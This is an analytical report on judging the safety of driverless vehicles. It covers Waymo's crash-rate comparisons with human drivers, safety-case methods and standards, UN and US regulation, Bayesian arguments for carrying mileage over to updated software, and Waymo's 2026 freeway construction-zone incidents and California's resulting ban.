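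Replacing only the San Francisco benchmark with IIHS's, corrected for unreported crashes, would lower Waymo's overall crash reduction from 82% to 71%. Dropping the correction everywhere as well would lower it to 57%. Both figures probably understate Waymo's advantage, because its cars do work in the crowded parts of the city. But they suggest that the overall advantage is real even with an unfavourable benchmark, and that its size depends heavily on how analysts treat San Francisco.

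### Newer cars, empty cars and late nights

Waymo's fleet is newer and probably better maintained than the average private car. Insurance claims give some idea of how much this matters. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises Di Lillo and colleagues' study of claims over 25.3 million miles, a collaboration between Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

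By these figures, drivers of recent models had roughly 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Newer cars therefore explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage. The study compared model years, so it doesn't isolate the effect of maintenance.

A better objection to the injury figures is that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS count were empty, so those crashes had fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured this effect using more serious crashes of driverless cars from several companies. Someone was hurt in 28% of these crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone.

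Empty trips can't explain why crashes are rarer. Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set them off are down by as much as injury crashes. Putting fewer people at risk is also a benefit, although empty trips add traffic. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, a driverless car could drive five miles for each human mile it replaced and still be in fewer injury crashes.

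Night driving probably makes Waymo's record look worse than it should. Waymo says the overnight share of its driving is about four times the average person's, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo's benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day because the public mileage data don't include it.

An assessor may also object to using the average driver as the standard. A benchmark for sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but Waymo says that data on their mileage aren't readily available. On IIHS's figures, careful drivers would have to crash 68% less often than average to match Waymo. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) instead compared early driverless cars in San Francisco with professional drivers working for Uber and other ride-hail services, but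 Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless miles for its pilot service.

### How much depends on the companies

Waymo wrote the 56.7-million-mile study and produces the running totals. A peer-reviewed journal published the study, and Waymo lets anyone download the crash list and mileage. The IIHS study is a stronger check because outsiders chose the method. But it still relies on Waymo's mileage figures and on descriptions the companies wrote.

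Waymo would need to have overstated its miles more than threefold for its true crash rate to match the human one. The companies' descriptions of crashes are a more realistic concern. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from these descriptions and told it to consider only the points of contact. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model agreed in only seven. The way a company describes a crash can evidently influence a reader despite such an instruction.

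Companies can also omit details from their crash reports. Teoh and colleagues cite NHTSA's 2024 settlement with Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, which had not fully reported a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. They also found that nearly all the crash descriptions were redacted, some of them completely. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same problem with federal records of Tesla's supervised systems.

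### Being hit from behind

Unnecessary braking can contribute to rear-end crashes. IIHS found that in two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but this estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 65% less often to 3% more often.

Jang compared automated cars with human drivers without using mileage. In a rear-end crash between two human drivers, one hits the other, so human drivers overall hit and are hit equally often. Among the more serious crashes, automated cars rear-ended another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. If automated cars are hit unusually often because they brake hard, this ratio exaggerates how good they are at avoiding the car ahead. The lower rate of being hit that IIHS found is some reassurance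 about Waymo, but Zoox has a history of unnecessary hard braking, so the assessor should check each company separately.

### What the crash record leaves out

The comparison leaves out harm that doesn't involve a collision. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a driverless Waymo blocking an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March. Companies rarely have to report such delays to the federal government. Crash counts also omit the construction-zone incidents that led to California's freeway order.

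Waymo's comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed to them. This matches police records, which don't count untouched vehicles either. But if a Waymo stops abruptly and two cars behind it collide, the crash doesn't count against Waymo.

Freeway driving is another large gap in the evidence. Freeways accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS cities, but the IIHS data end before Waymo's public freeway rides in California began, and Waymo's own comparison covers only surface streets. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), also at Waymo, have calculated separate freeway benchmarks for future use. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo has for now stopped freeway driving in all its markets, so it isn't gathering the miles needed for that comparison.

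Changes in the reporting rules make trends hard to follow. Since June 16, 2025, companies have reported only crashes above a damage threshold closer to the one for human drivers. A fall in reports after that date could simply mean that minor bumps no longer count.

Treating towing as a sign of a severe crash also makes automated cars look worse than they are, because operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even when the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was.

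### Other fleets

Companies don't have to publish their mileage, and most publish little or none. IIHS counted 10 police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles, including supervised ones, but without the mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether that is many or few.

Jang's method partly avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crashes. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. But a company's cars could have this favourable mix and still crash far too often. Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes in Jang's data from 2021 to 2024, so the overall pattern may not hold for a smaller company.

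Tesla has released a mileage figure, but it is small. In July 2026, the company said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). At the IIHS rate, average human drivers would have about 1.5 police-reported crashes over that distance, and none 21% of the time. Tesla also decides which incidents count as notable.

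Tesla then launched a service with its Cybercab, and within about two months the cars had been in eight crashes, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. If all eight were serious enough for a police report, the cars would need to have driven about two million miles to match the crash rate of average human drivers.

It can also be unclear who was driving. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four more crash reports from Tesla in July, one of them classed as a remote-operator collision. If a person was steering remotely, the crash is evidence about remote driving, not the software. Teoh and colleagues note that the federal data don't show whether a remote person controlled the car or only advised it.

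Driverless trucks need their own benchmark, based on human truck drivers on the same freeways. The federal order doesn't require their operators to publish mileage either. Robotaxis in China are outside NHTSA's authority, so judging them would take local crash reports and mileage, and a benchmark for Chinese drivers.

Teoh and colleagues want every operator of an American fleet to report its miles by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles separated. They also want one record per crash and standard codes for damage, so that researchers no longer have to read every description. They went through 736 crashes by hand for their own study, and they say this method can't keep up as the fleets grow.

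## Putting the evidence into a safety case and having it checked

Besides a crash record, a company can show an assessor track tests, simulations, hazard analyses and logs, which can add thousands of pages. A safety case organises this material into an argument. It starts with a claim about the system, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so that an outsider can trace a claim to its evidence and judge whether the evidence supports it.

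### One branch of the argument

Suppose a company claims that its car will not hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. Nobody could prove this, because some pedestrians will step out a metre from the bumper. The company therefore limits the claim to cases where the road is dry, the car passes the van at no more than 20 mph, and the pedestrian comes into view at least 12 metres ahead.

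The claim now splits into three smaller claims about detection, response and braking. If the car detects the pedestrian within 0.3 seconds and starts to brake within another 0.2, it travels 4.5 metres before it starts to slow down. Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 5.7 metres, so the car stops after 10.2 metres, with 1.8 metres to spare. This arithmetic is the argument that the larger claim is true if the three smaller ones are.

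| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the pedestrian within 0.3 s | 3,000 test encounters kept out of the training data, none detected late | Nearly all the pedestrians were adults |
| Starts braking within another 0.2 s | Timing logs from the same tests | The computer may be slower on a crowded street |
| Brakes at 7 m/s² or more | Track stops with a full load and worn tyres | Some dry roads have loose gravel |

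By the same calculation as for miles without a death, 3,000 encounters without a late detection show with 95% confidence that detection is late in at most one encounter in 1,000. If the other two parts also fail in at most one encounter in 1,000, the car fails in at most three in 1,000, even if the failures are related.

Engineers call a doubt that could overturn a claim a defeater. Suppose new tests with child-sized dummies show that detection takes 0.6 seconds, because the network was trained on few examples of children. The car would then need nearly 13 metres to stop, and would hit a child 12 metres ahead at about 8 mph. The company could retrain the network and repeat the tests. Or it could have the car pass parked vans at 17 mph, which would bring the stopping distance back to 10.2 metres. Either way, the company should record the doubt and its resolution in the safety case.

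The assessor also has to look at what the conditions leave out, because otherwise a company could make almost any claim true by narrowing it. An adult who steps out eight metres ahead falls outside the claim, and the car would hit her at about 12 mph. Another branch of the safety case has to cover this situation, by estimating how often it happens and judging whether a careful driver would have passed the van more slowly.

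Splitting the claim this way is harder when a single neural network does all the driving, because it may not produce a separate detection that can be timed. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told the UN group on automated driving in October 2026 that it is hard to see how such systems make decisions, to reproduce their behaviour, and to find the root cause of a crash. Japan proposed that the group first identify the issues and then consider whether these systems need their own requirements. Meanwhile, a company can still time the whole sequence from the pedestrian's appearance to the first braking, but if the car brakes late, the assessor will find it harder to learn why.

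### What the engineering standards contribute

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, is one of four standards that cover different parts of this branch. It deals with faults such as a failed brake valve or a frozen computer. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver, if there is one, could still keep control. Hazards with higher ratings need more rigorous design and testing.

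ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A camera may work as designed and still not give the software enough information to pick out a child in a dark coat beside a dark van. The Waymo car that drove into floodwater in April 2026 had this kind of problem, because it detected the water but responded badly.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for machine learning, including how a company chooses, labels and checks its training data. Before any track test with a child-sized dummy, an assessor using it would ask how many children appear in that data.

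UL 4600, a 2020 standard for safety cases, has a long list of topics that a case must either cover or justify leaving out. It also calls for independent assessment. The safety engineer Phil Koopman led the drafting. The standard sets no maximum crash rate, so a company can follow it and still have a car that a regulator considers too dangerous.

### What the UN rules demand

Approval under the UN rules centers on the safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chairs the group that drafted the rules, told the UN forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

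The manufacturer first needs a safety management system, meaning defined responsibilities and procedures for finding and handling hazards. It must cover the driving system's whole life, from development to use on the road, and internal and external auditors must check it periodically, according to Sidley. Under wording proposed for the UN guidance, the approval authority would verify that the manufacturer's safety policy covers its principles, the risks it recognises, its organisational structure, evidence of its commitment, and how it engages staff in a safety culture (GlobalAutoRegs).

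Such an audit can reveal that nobody at the company is responsible for deciding which pedestrians to include in tests, but not that the car is slow to detect children. A company can also write an excellent policy and ignore it, so an auditor learns more by tracing a few real hazards from the first report to the repair.

The evidence comes next, from methods that meet the rules' credibility requirements for simulators and other tests. The safety case has to use this evidence to show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable and that the system matches a competent and careful driver. The rules also contain general requirements without numerical limits, for example that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) expects regulators to audit the manufacturer's analysis of scenarios to check that it covers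 reasonably foreseeable conditions. In the example, regulators would ask why the company chose 12 metres.

The car must also record safety-related data and protect it from tampering. Sidley says the output must be in standard formats and include the information needed to interpret it. These requirements matter because investigators should not have to depend on the company's account of a crash. But a record of only when the car braked would not show whether it detected the hazard late or responded late.

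Finally, the manufacturer has to monitor its cars in service, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use what it learns to revise its list of hazards. So if one of its cars hits a child who was hidden behind a van, the manufacturer should reopen the branch about pedestrians, even if the car met every condition in it.

The text leaves so much to judgement that two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same case. For the forum's November 2026 session, the UN working party submitted a guidance document that covers how to structure a safety case, among many other topics. A new workshop where experts can compare how they apply the rules first met on October 15, co-chaired by Canada, France and Japan, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

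### Approval and self-certification

Once UN Regulation No. 185 is in force, a national authority will review the safety case before approving the system. According to the United Nations, other countries that apply the regulation will recognise the approval, but a country may accept the regulation and give notice that it won't apply it when it takes effect.

Mutual recognition spares manufacturers from repeating the approval process in every country, but a pedestrian in one country may then depend on a review done in another. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the rules on the competence of approval authorities apply to those that receive an approval. Britain's representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it (GlobalAutoRegs). A manufacturer could therefore look for the least demanding authority, so the others have good reason to ask to see the review.

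Countries can adapt Global Technical Regulation No. 26 to their own law. China's representative described national rules that are based on the draft but more detailed. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text.

American manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles. In May 2026, Inside Global Tech noted that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force, so manufacturers had no specific federal standard to certify these systems against. NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance from 2017, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. The revised guidance may include a chapter on safety cases, and the agency is taking comments until at least July 31, 2027. States can require their own permits, as California does.

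Under self-certification, a company can introduce an improvement without waiting for an official who may understand the technology less well than its engineers. It also can't defend itself later by pointing to the government's approval of its safety case. But the first outside scrutiny may come after the cars are on the road. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026), a highly critical article, describes a NHTSA investigation of Tesla's Cybercab that began when the cars were already in use in Austin.

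Prior review seems especially valuable for a driverless fleet because the cars all share the same software flaws. Its value depends on whether the authority has people who can judge the strength of an argument regardless of its length.

### The American bill

U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), House bill H.R. 7390, would require manufacturers to develop a safety case before selling an automated driving system or a vehicle equipped with one, but it would not require anyone to approve the case. The Secretary of Transportation would have until September 30, 2027 to issue a safety standard requiring a case for each version of the system.

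The safety case would have to describe the hardware and software, the operating conditions, the hazard analyses and the manufacturer's criteria for judging the system acceptable. It would also have to explain how the system provides a list of required abilities, such as recognising the limits of its operating conditions and responding to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses. These requirements are fairly detailed, but the manufacturer would set the acceptance criteria itself.

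The manufacturer would have to hand over the case only if the Secretary asked for it. At a hearing on the draft in January 2026, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called the requirements "problematic" because companies would not have to submit their cases routinely, according to Smart Cities Dive. The text Representative Bob Latta introduced three weeks later still has this gap. NHTSA might not read a case until after a crash, when it would be too late to question the 12 metres.

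The agency's power to request a safety case at any time still gives companies some reason to keep theirs in order, provided the agency asks often enough and has the staff to read what it receives. Submitting the cases routinely would add little work for companies, since they would have to write the documents anyway.

The bill would also stop states from banning the sale of a system whose manufacturer had developed a safety case, even if no federal official had read it. A state could still enforce its traffic laws and regulate registration and insurance, and injured people could still sue. It is less clear whether a state could keep a fleet off its freeways, as California did in November, because the bill's wording is more about selling and introducing vehicles than about where they drive.

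One provision would help with comparing crash rates by requiring companies to report their mileage every quarter, as the IIHS researchers want. But the requirement would last only five years and would not include the breakdown by location that a fair comparison needs.

A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 on February 10, according to Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Debbie Dingell, the Democrat who had written the draft with Latta, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the bill. By June, the full committee had not reached a bipartisan agreement, though its leaders hoped to attach the bill to a large transport funding package (Peters, Fischer and Little, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026).

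That package was still unfinished in mid-November, when Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that campaigners wanted the House to abandon its version after the Democrats' election victory. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the transport committee, said he would not start from scratch. The SELF DRIVE Act therefore remains a proposal in December 2026. It will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it before ending on January 3, 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

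### Aurora's case for driverless trucks

The transport package, which a House committee approved in May by 62 votes to 2, has separate provisions for heavy vehicles. A manufacturer would self-certify that its driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver, and would need a safety case to support this (Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*). The SELF DRIVE Act requires only the absence of unreasonable risk, so a truck maker would have to defend a comparison with human drivers that a robotaxi company could leave out.

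Aurora, which develops driverless highway trucks, published the outline of its safety case in 2021, well before any such duty existed. The top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five other claims support it. The vehicle must be safe in normal operation, when something fails, and when people misuse it or unavoidable events occur. The company must find and correct safety problems, and the organisation as a whole must be trustworthy.

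The last two claims strengthen the outline because they cover the company as well as the truck. Good test results mean less if engineers are afraid to report bad ones. But "acceptably safe" has no meaning until somebody sets a limit, and the outline doesn't set one.

Before its launch, Aurora told investors what percentage of its safety case was complete. That percentage measures progress on the argument, not how safe the truck is. If a case is 99% complete, the missing 1% may be a formality, or it may be the evidence that the truck can detect a person beside a broken-down car at night. Aurora delayed its launch from the end of 2024 to April 2025 to finish the work, so the safety case did affect when it launched.

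Aurora itself then decided that the case was complete and began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston. A board of outside experts, including former heads of NHTSA and IIHS, advises the company but doesn't license it. Texas did not yet require a permit, and no federal agency had to accept the case.

Within weeks, the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, asked for a person in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed but maintained that the truck could operate safely without an observer. Paccar, which had its own reputation and liability at stake, had asked for a precaution that Aurora's safety case did not require. Outsiders could not tell who was right because they had no access to the evidence about the prototype parts.

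Aurora also published a safety report that describes, among other things, where its trucks drive and how remote staff help them. It did not publish the full safety case with the test results and thresholds behind each claim. Readers would need these details to check the claims. For example, a loaded truck that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 120 metres to stop from 65 mph. To judge a claim that the truck avoids people on the road, a reader would need to know how often it recognises them from further away than that, in the dark and in rain.

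Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a full safety case could expose trade secrets or help an attacker. But a company could publish its thresholds, the number of tests and any unresolved doubts without revealing its software, and let an independent assessor read the rest.

### The Nimrod criticism

A company usually starts writing a safety case when it already wants to launch, so its staff may look for evidence that supports launching. The best-known warning about this comes from military aviation. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

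Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably come into contact with a hot air duct. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 that should have revealed this danger. Instead, the people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry. Haddon-Cave wrote that the exercise had become paperwork and box-ticking.

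The same reasoning could tempt a robotaxi company. After 271 million driverless miles, an engineer might find an unexplained delay in detecting children. Those miles may include very few children who stepped out at a distance where the delay mattered, so the engineer could be wrong to conclude that a serious delay would have badly hurt somebody by now.

The wording of the SELF DRIVE Act does little to discourage this. The Act requires claims, arguments and evidence that "support the conclusion of the manufacturer" about risk, but not evidence against that conclusion or a review by anyone outside the company. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find what they are looking for, and that engineers should try to show how it could be unsafe.

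Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them short and easy to understand, and having people who know the aircraft write them.

### Finding out that the case is wrong

An independent assessor is one remedy, but independence from the manufacturer is not enough. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the defence company acting as independent assessor for the Nimrod, had supported signing off BAE Systems' work without reading the reports. An assessor also needs access to the original data, time to examine it, and the power to withhold approval, and should receive the same fee whatever the verdict.

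Nobody can check every page, so the choice of sample matters. Suppose a case has 400 claims, and the evidence for 40 of them is faulty. An assessor who traces 20 claims at random back to the original data has an 88% chance of finding at least one with faulty evidence. If only eight claims have faulty evidence, the chance falls to about a third. She should also pick some claims deliberately, starting with those whose failure would kill someone.

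The company can also record the arguments against its own claims. Under Assurance 2.0, a method from the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, the company actively looks for these arguments, called defeaters, and keeps them in the record with the answers. A later reader can then see that somebody worried about children, what tests followed, and who decided the answer was good enough. A company could fill the list with doubts that are easy to answer, so the assessor should add some of her own and refuse to count a claim as supported while a serious doubt remains unanswered.

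Even a good list of doubts includes only those that people thought of before launch. UL 4600 therefore calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements from service that can show that a particular claim is false. For example, a company might claim that its car detects a pedestrian late no more than once in 1,000 encounters. If the fleet has 50,000 such encounters in a month, it should have at most about 50 late detections. If the company finds 80, the claim is almost certainly false, even if no car has hit anyone, because if it were true, chance would produce that many less than once in 10,000 months.

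Choosing a good indicator is harder when it has to represent danger in general. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the European Commission presented the UN group with tests of two candidates, distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision. The tests used recordings of American drivers that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When one crash was compared with one stretch of normal driving, the crash scored as riskier about 88% of the time using distance and about 83% using time to collision.

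These are respectable scores, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would still be false. Suppose an indicator flags 80% of the stretches of driving that end in a crash and 20% of those that don't, and one stretch in 10,000 ends in a crash. It would raise about 2,500 false alarms for every crash it correctly flagged. It could still show whether a fleet's driving was getting worse from month to month. However, results from human drivers may not carry over to automated ones.

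An indicator can also miss the most serious failures. If the car never detects a pedestrian, its log contains no late detection to count. The company therefore has to search a sample of the raw recordings for people the car missed, using reviewers or software not involved in the original drive.

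## Renewing, withdrawing and restoring approval after launch

A safety case for self-driving cars describes one version of the software, driving in specified places, at the time of approval. The company then updates the software, expands to new cities and buys new vehicles, so the approval gradually comes to cover a system that nobody has assessed. The authority that granted the approval has to decide which changes need a new review, how much of the old evidence still applies, and when to take the cars off the road.

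### Why evidence ages

Bryan Reimer of MIT cautioned Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles are constantly changing, so many of the miles in its crash record may have been driven by a different system from the one on the road today.

A software update can add a fault as well as fix one. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists the affected software as every version from the August 20, 2025 release up to, but not including, the November 5 release. If the August release introduced the fault, as this implies, Waymo could not have found it in the 56.7 million driverless miles its cars had completed by January 2025.

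The repair may not have worked either. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that recall had fixed the problem, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said all its cars had the corrected software.

That is worrying, but the repair may still have helped. Suppose cars passed stopped buses illegally 10 times in 10,000 encounters before the repair and 15 times in 60,000 afterwards. Most incidents would have happened after the repair, even though the rate had fallen by three quarters. To judge the repair, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered in each period.

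Changes to a neural network are particularly hard to confine. When engineers retrain one to recognise traffic cones better, they adjust many of its internal numbers at once, which can also affect how it handles cyclists. They therefore run the old and new versions on the same scenarios. Suppose the old version fails 50 of 100,000 scenarios and the new one fails 40. The new version may have fixed 30 of the old failures and introduced 20 new ones, which an assessor who looks only at the totals will miss.

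A change in a service can make existing evidence out of date even if the software stays the same. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) enlarged Waymo's permitted area in November 2025. Until then, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, the cars could operate only on the San Francisco Peninsula, in San Jose and mainly within the Los Angeles city limits. A letter from Huneycutt (2026) of the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger service in driverless cars, describes a Waymo request covering both the larger area and a new vehicle, the Ojai. The old record supports the new service less well when both the area and the vehicle change than when only one does.

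### Carrying old miles over to a changed system

Throwing away all the old miles after every update would be too strict, since most of the system usually stays the same. The 2020 study by Zhao and colleagues, which introduced the conservative Bayesian method for counting miles, extends it to changed systems. The assessor must also state how confident she is that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one.

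Let *θ* be her prior confidence that the old version met its design goal, and *φ* her confidence that the new one is no worse. The old version has driven *A* miles without a death and the new version *B* miles. If *p* is the highest acceptable death rate, her final confidence *c* that the new version meets it follows, to a close approximation, from

*c*/(1 − *c*) = (*θ* + *φ* − 1) / [(1 − *θ*) exp(−*p*(*A* + *B*)) + (1 − *φ*) exp(−*pB*)]

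The denominator accounts for two ways the updated car could be too dangerous. One is that both versions may be slightly too dangerous, which becomes less likely with every clean mile driven by either version. The other is that the old version may have been almost perfect and the update made the car slightly too dangerous. Only clean miles by the new version make this less likely, because an almost perfect old version would have had a clean record anyway.

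If *p* is the human death rate and *θ* is 90%, the old version needs 69 million clean miles for 95% confidence, as calculated earlier. If the assessor is certain that the update made nothing worse, the same confidence applies to the new version, which needs no miles of its own. If she is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million. Zhao and colleagues find that at 80% it needs around 170 million, more than twice as many as the old version.

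If the old version had driven about 93 million miles, the assessor who is 99% sure would again need none from the new version. But an assessor who is 80% sure would need at least 160 million clean miles from the new version, however far the old one had driven. Beyond a certain point, extra old miles even raise the requirement, because they suggest that the old version was exceptionally good, which makes the second doubt more serious.

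An assessor with all this evidence could need more miles than one who starts from scratch, because the 69 million miles depended on 90% confidence in the old version's design. If the company repeats its checks on the new version and they justify the same 90% confidence, the assessor can use that confidence directly and again needs only 69 million miles.

At its pace in the first half of 2026, Waymo takes just over a month to drive 19 million miles and ten months to drive 170 million. The company will probably have updated the software again by then, so its comparison tests matter more than its accumulated mileage.

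The same calculation applies when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city. The assessor then needs to be confident that the new city is no more dangerous for the car than the old one. That confidence may be reasonable for a neighbouring suburb with similar streets, but it is much harder to justify when the car moves from city streets to freeways, where it needs four times the distance to stop.

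### Expanding in stages

Companies commonly start with a small fleet and enlarge it if nothing goes wrong. Waymo, for example, runs closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads before it expands, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2021), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out when this gradual expansion is sound. They call it bootstrapping because each period of safe operation supplies some of the confidence needed for the next.

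An assessor can ask how likely a serious accident is during the next stage, given that none has happened so far. This is a more modest question than whether the car is safer than human drivers, and the assessor can often answer it long before a fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles.

Suppose she is 90% confident that a car has no dangerous fault and would practically never kill anyone. She knows nothing about how deadly a fault would be. The fleet drives 10 million miles without a death, and the company wants to drive 10 million more.

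After a car has driven 10 million miles without a death, the risk of a death in the next 10 million miles is at most 2.6%, if the car initially had a 10% chance of being faulty. The risk is highest if a faulty car causes about one death per 14 million miles, because a much deadlier car would probably have killed someone already, and a much less deadly one probably won't kill anyone in the next stage. A car with that death rate has a 49% chance of driving the first 10 million miles without a death, so the clean record lowers the probability that the car is faulty from 10% to 5.1%. If it is faulty, it has a 51% chance of killing someone in the next 10 million miles, and 51% of 5.1% is 2.6%. Average human drivers would have about a 10% chance of at least one death over the same distance.

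The limit depends on the size of the next stage relative to the miles already driven, as the table shows.

| Next stage, compared with clean miles so far | Highest risk of a death if 90% confident at the start | If 50% confident |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as long | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| As long | 2.6% | 17% |
| Three times as long | 4.9% | 30% |
| Ten times as long | 7.3% | 40% |

A company could double its total mileage at each stage, from 10 million miles to 20 million and then 40 million, with a risk of at most 2.6% each time. If it multiplied the fleet by ten after the first stage, the maximum risk would be much higher, and faulty cars could kill several people before anyone reacted.

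The argument holds only if the danger per mile stays the same from one stage to the next. An update, a new city, a worse season or a larger fleet that overloads the remote staff can change that danger. The company must also detect and report every accident of the kind in question. If it repairs the car after a death and starts counting again from zero, the assessor needs new reasons to keep her original 90%.

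The starting confidence is the weakest part, as it is when the assessor counts miles. No real car is perfect either. If a good car causes one death in 9.2 billion miles, its imperfection adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to the risk in a stage of 10 million miles, but about ten points in a stage of a billion miles. Bootstrapping is therefore most useful early on, and assessors eventually have to judge a large fleet by its measured death rate.

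An assessor who is worried about a more common problem also needs to count something other than deaths. A fleet could pass every stage without killing anyone while repeatedly driving into closed lanes.

### Waymo's freeway service

Waymo drove on California freeways for years before it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had the service: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

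The first incidents in Waymo's recall filings to NHTSA happened in Phoenix, where one car drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks on April 11, 2026, and five more did so on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make the cars better at detecting and responding to closures.

On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where people were working. The company said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. On June 8, its safety board decided to recall the software in 3,871 vehicles.

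Waymo's recall filing of June 17 described the repair only in general terms. An amended filing on July 2 gives the details. The new software recognised freeway construction zones better, gave them higher priority than other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. All its driverless cars had the update by June 29.

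The filing dates the return to the freeways to June 25. Press reports, including *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026), published on July 29, date it about a month later. The earlier date may refer to driving without public passengers.

The cars then started entering closed lanes again. Waymo's next recall lists eight events between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

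| Dates in 2026 | Incursions | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6 | Restricted freeway driving, then improved awareness of closures |
| May 18 | 7 | Paused freeway rides, updated the software and filed a recall |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Still had cars on freeways on November 9 |
| November 9 | 3 | Paused freeway rides nationwide and filed another recall |

California's order cited two incidents. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder, according to Rivers, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down, according to Potter.

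The DMV's order took effect on November 11 and became public on November 17. It restricts both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department told KQED that the incursions had continued despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents.

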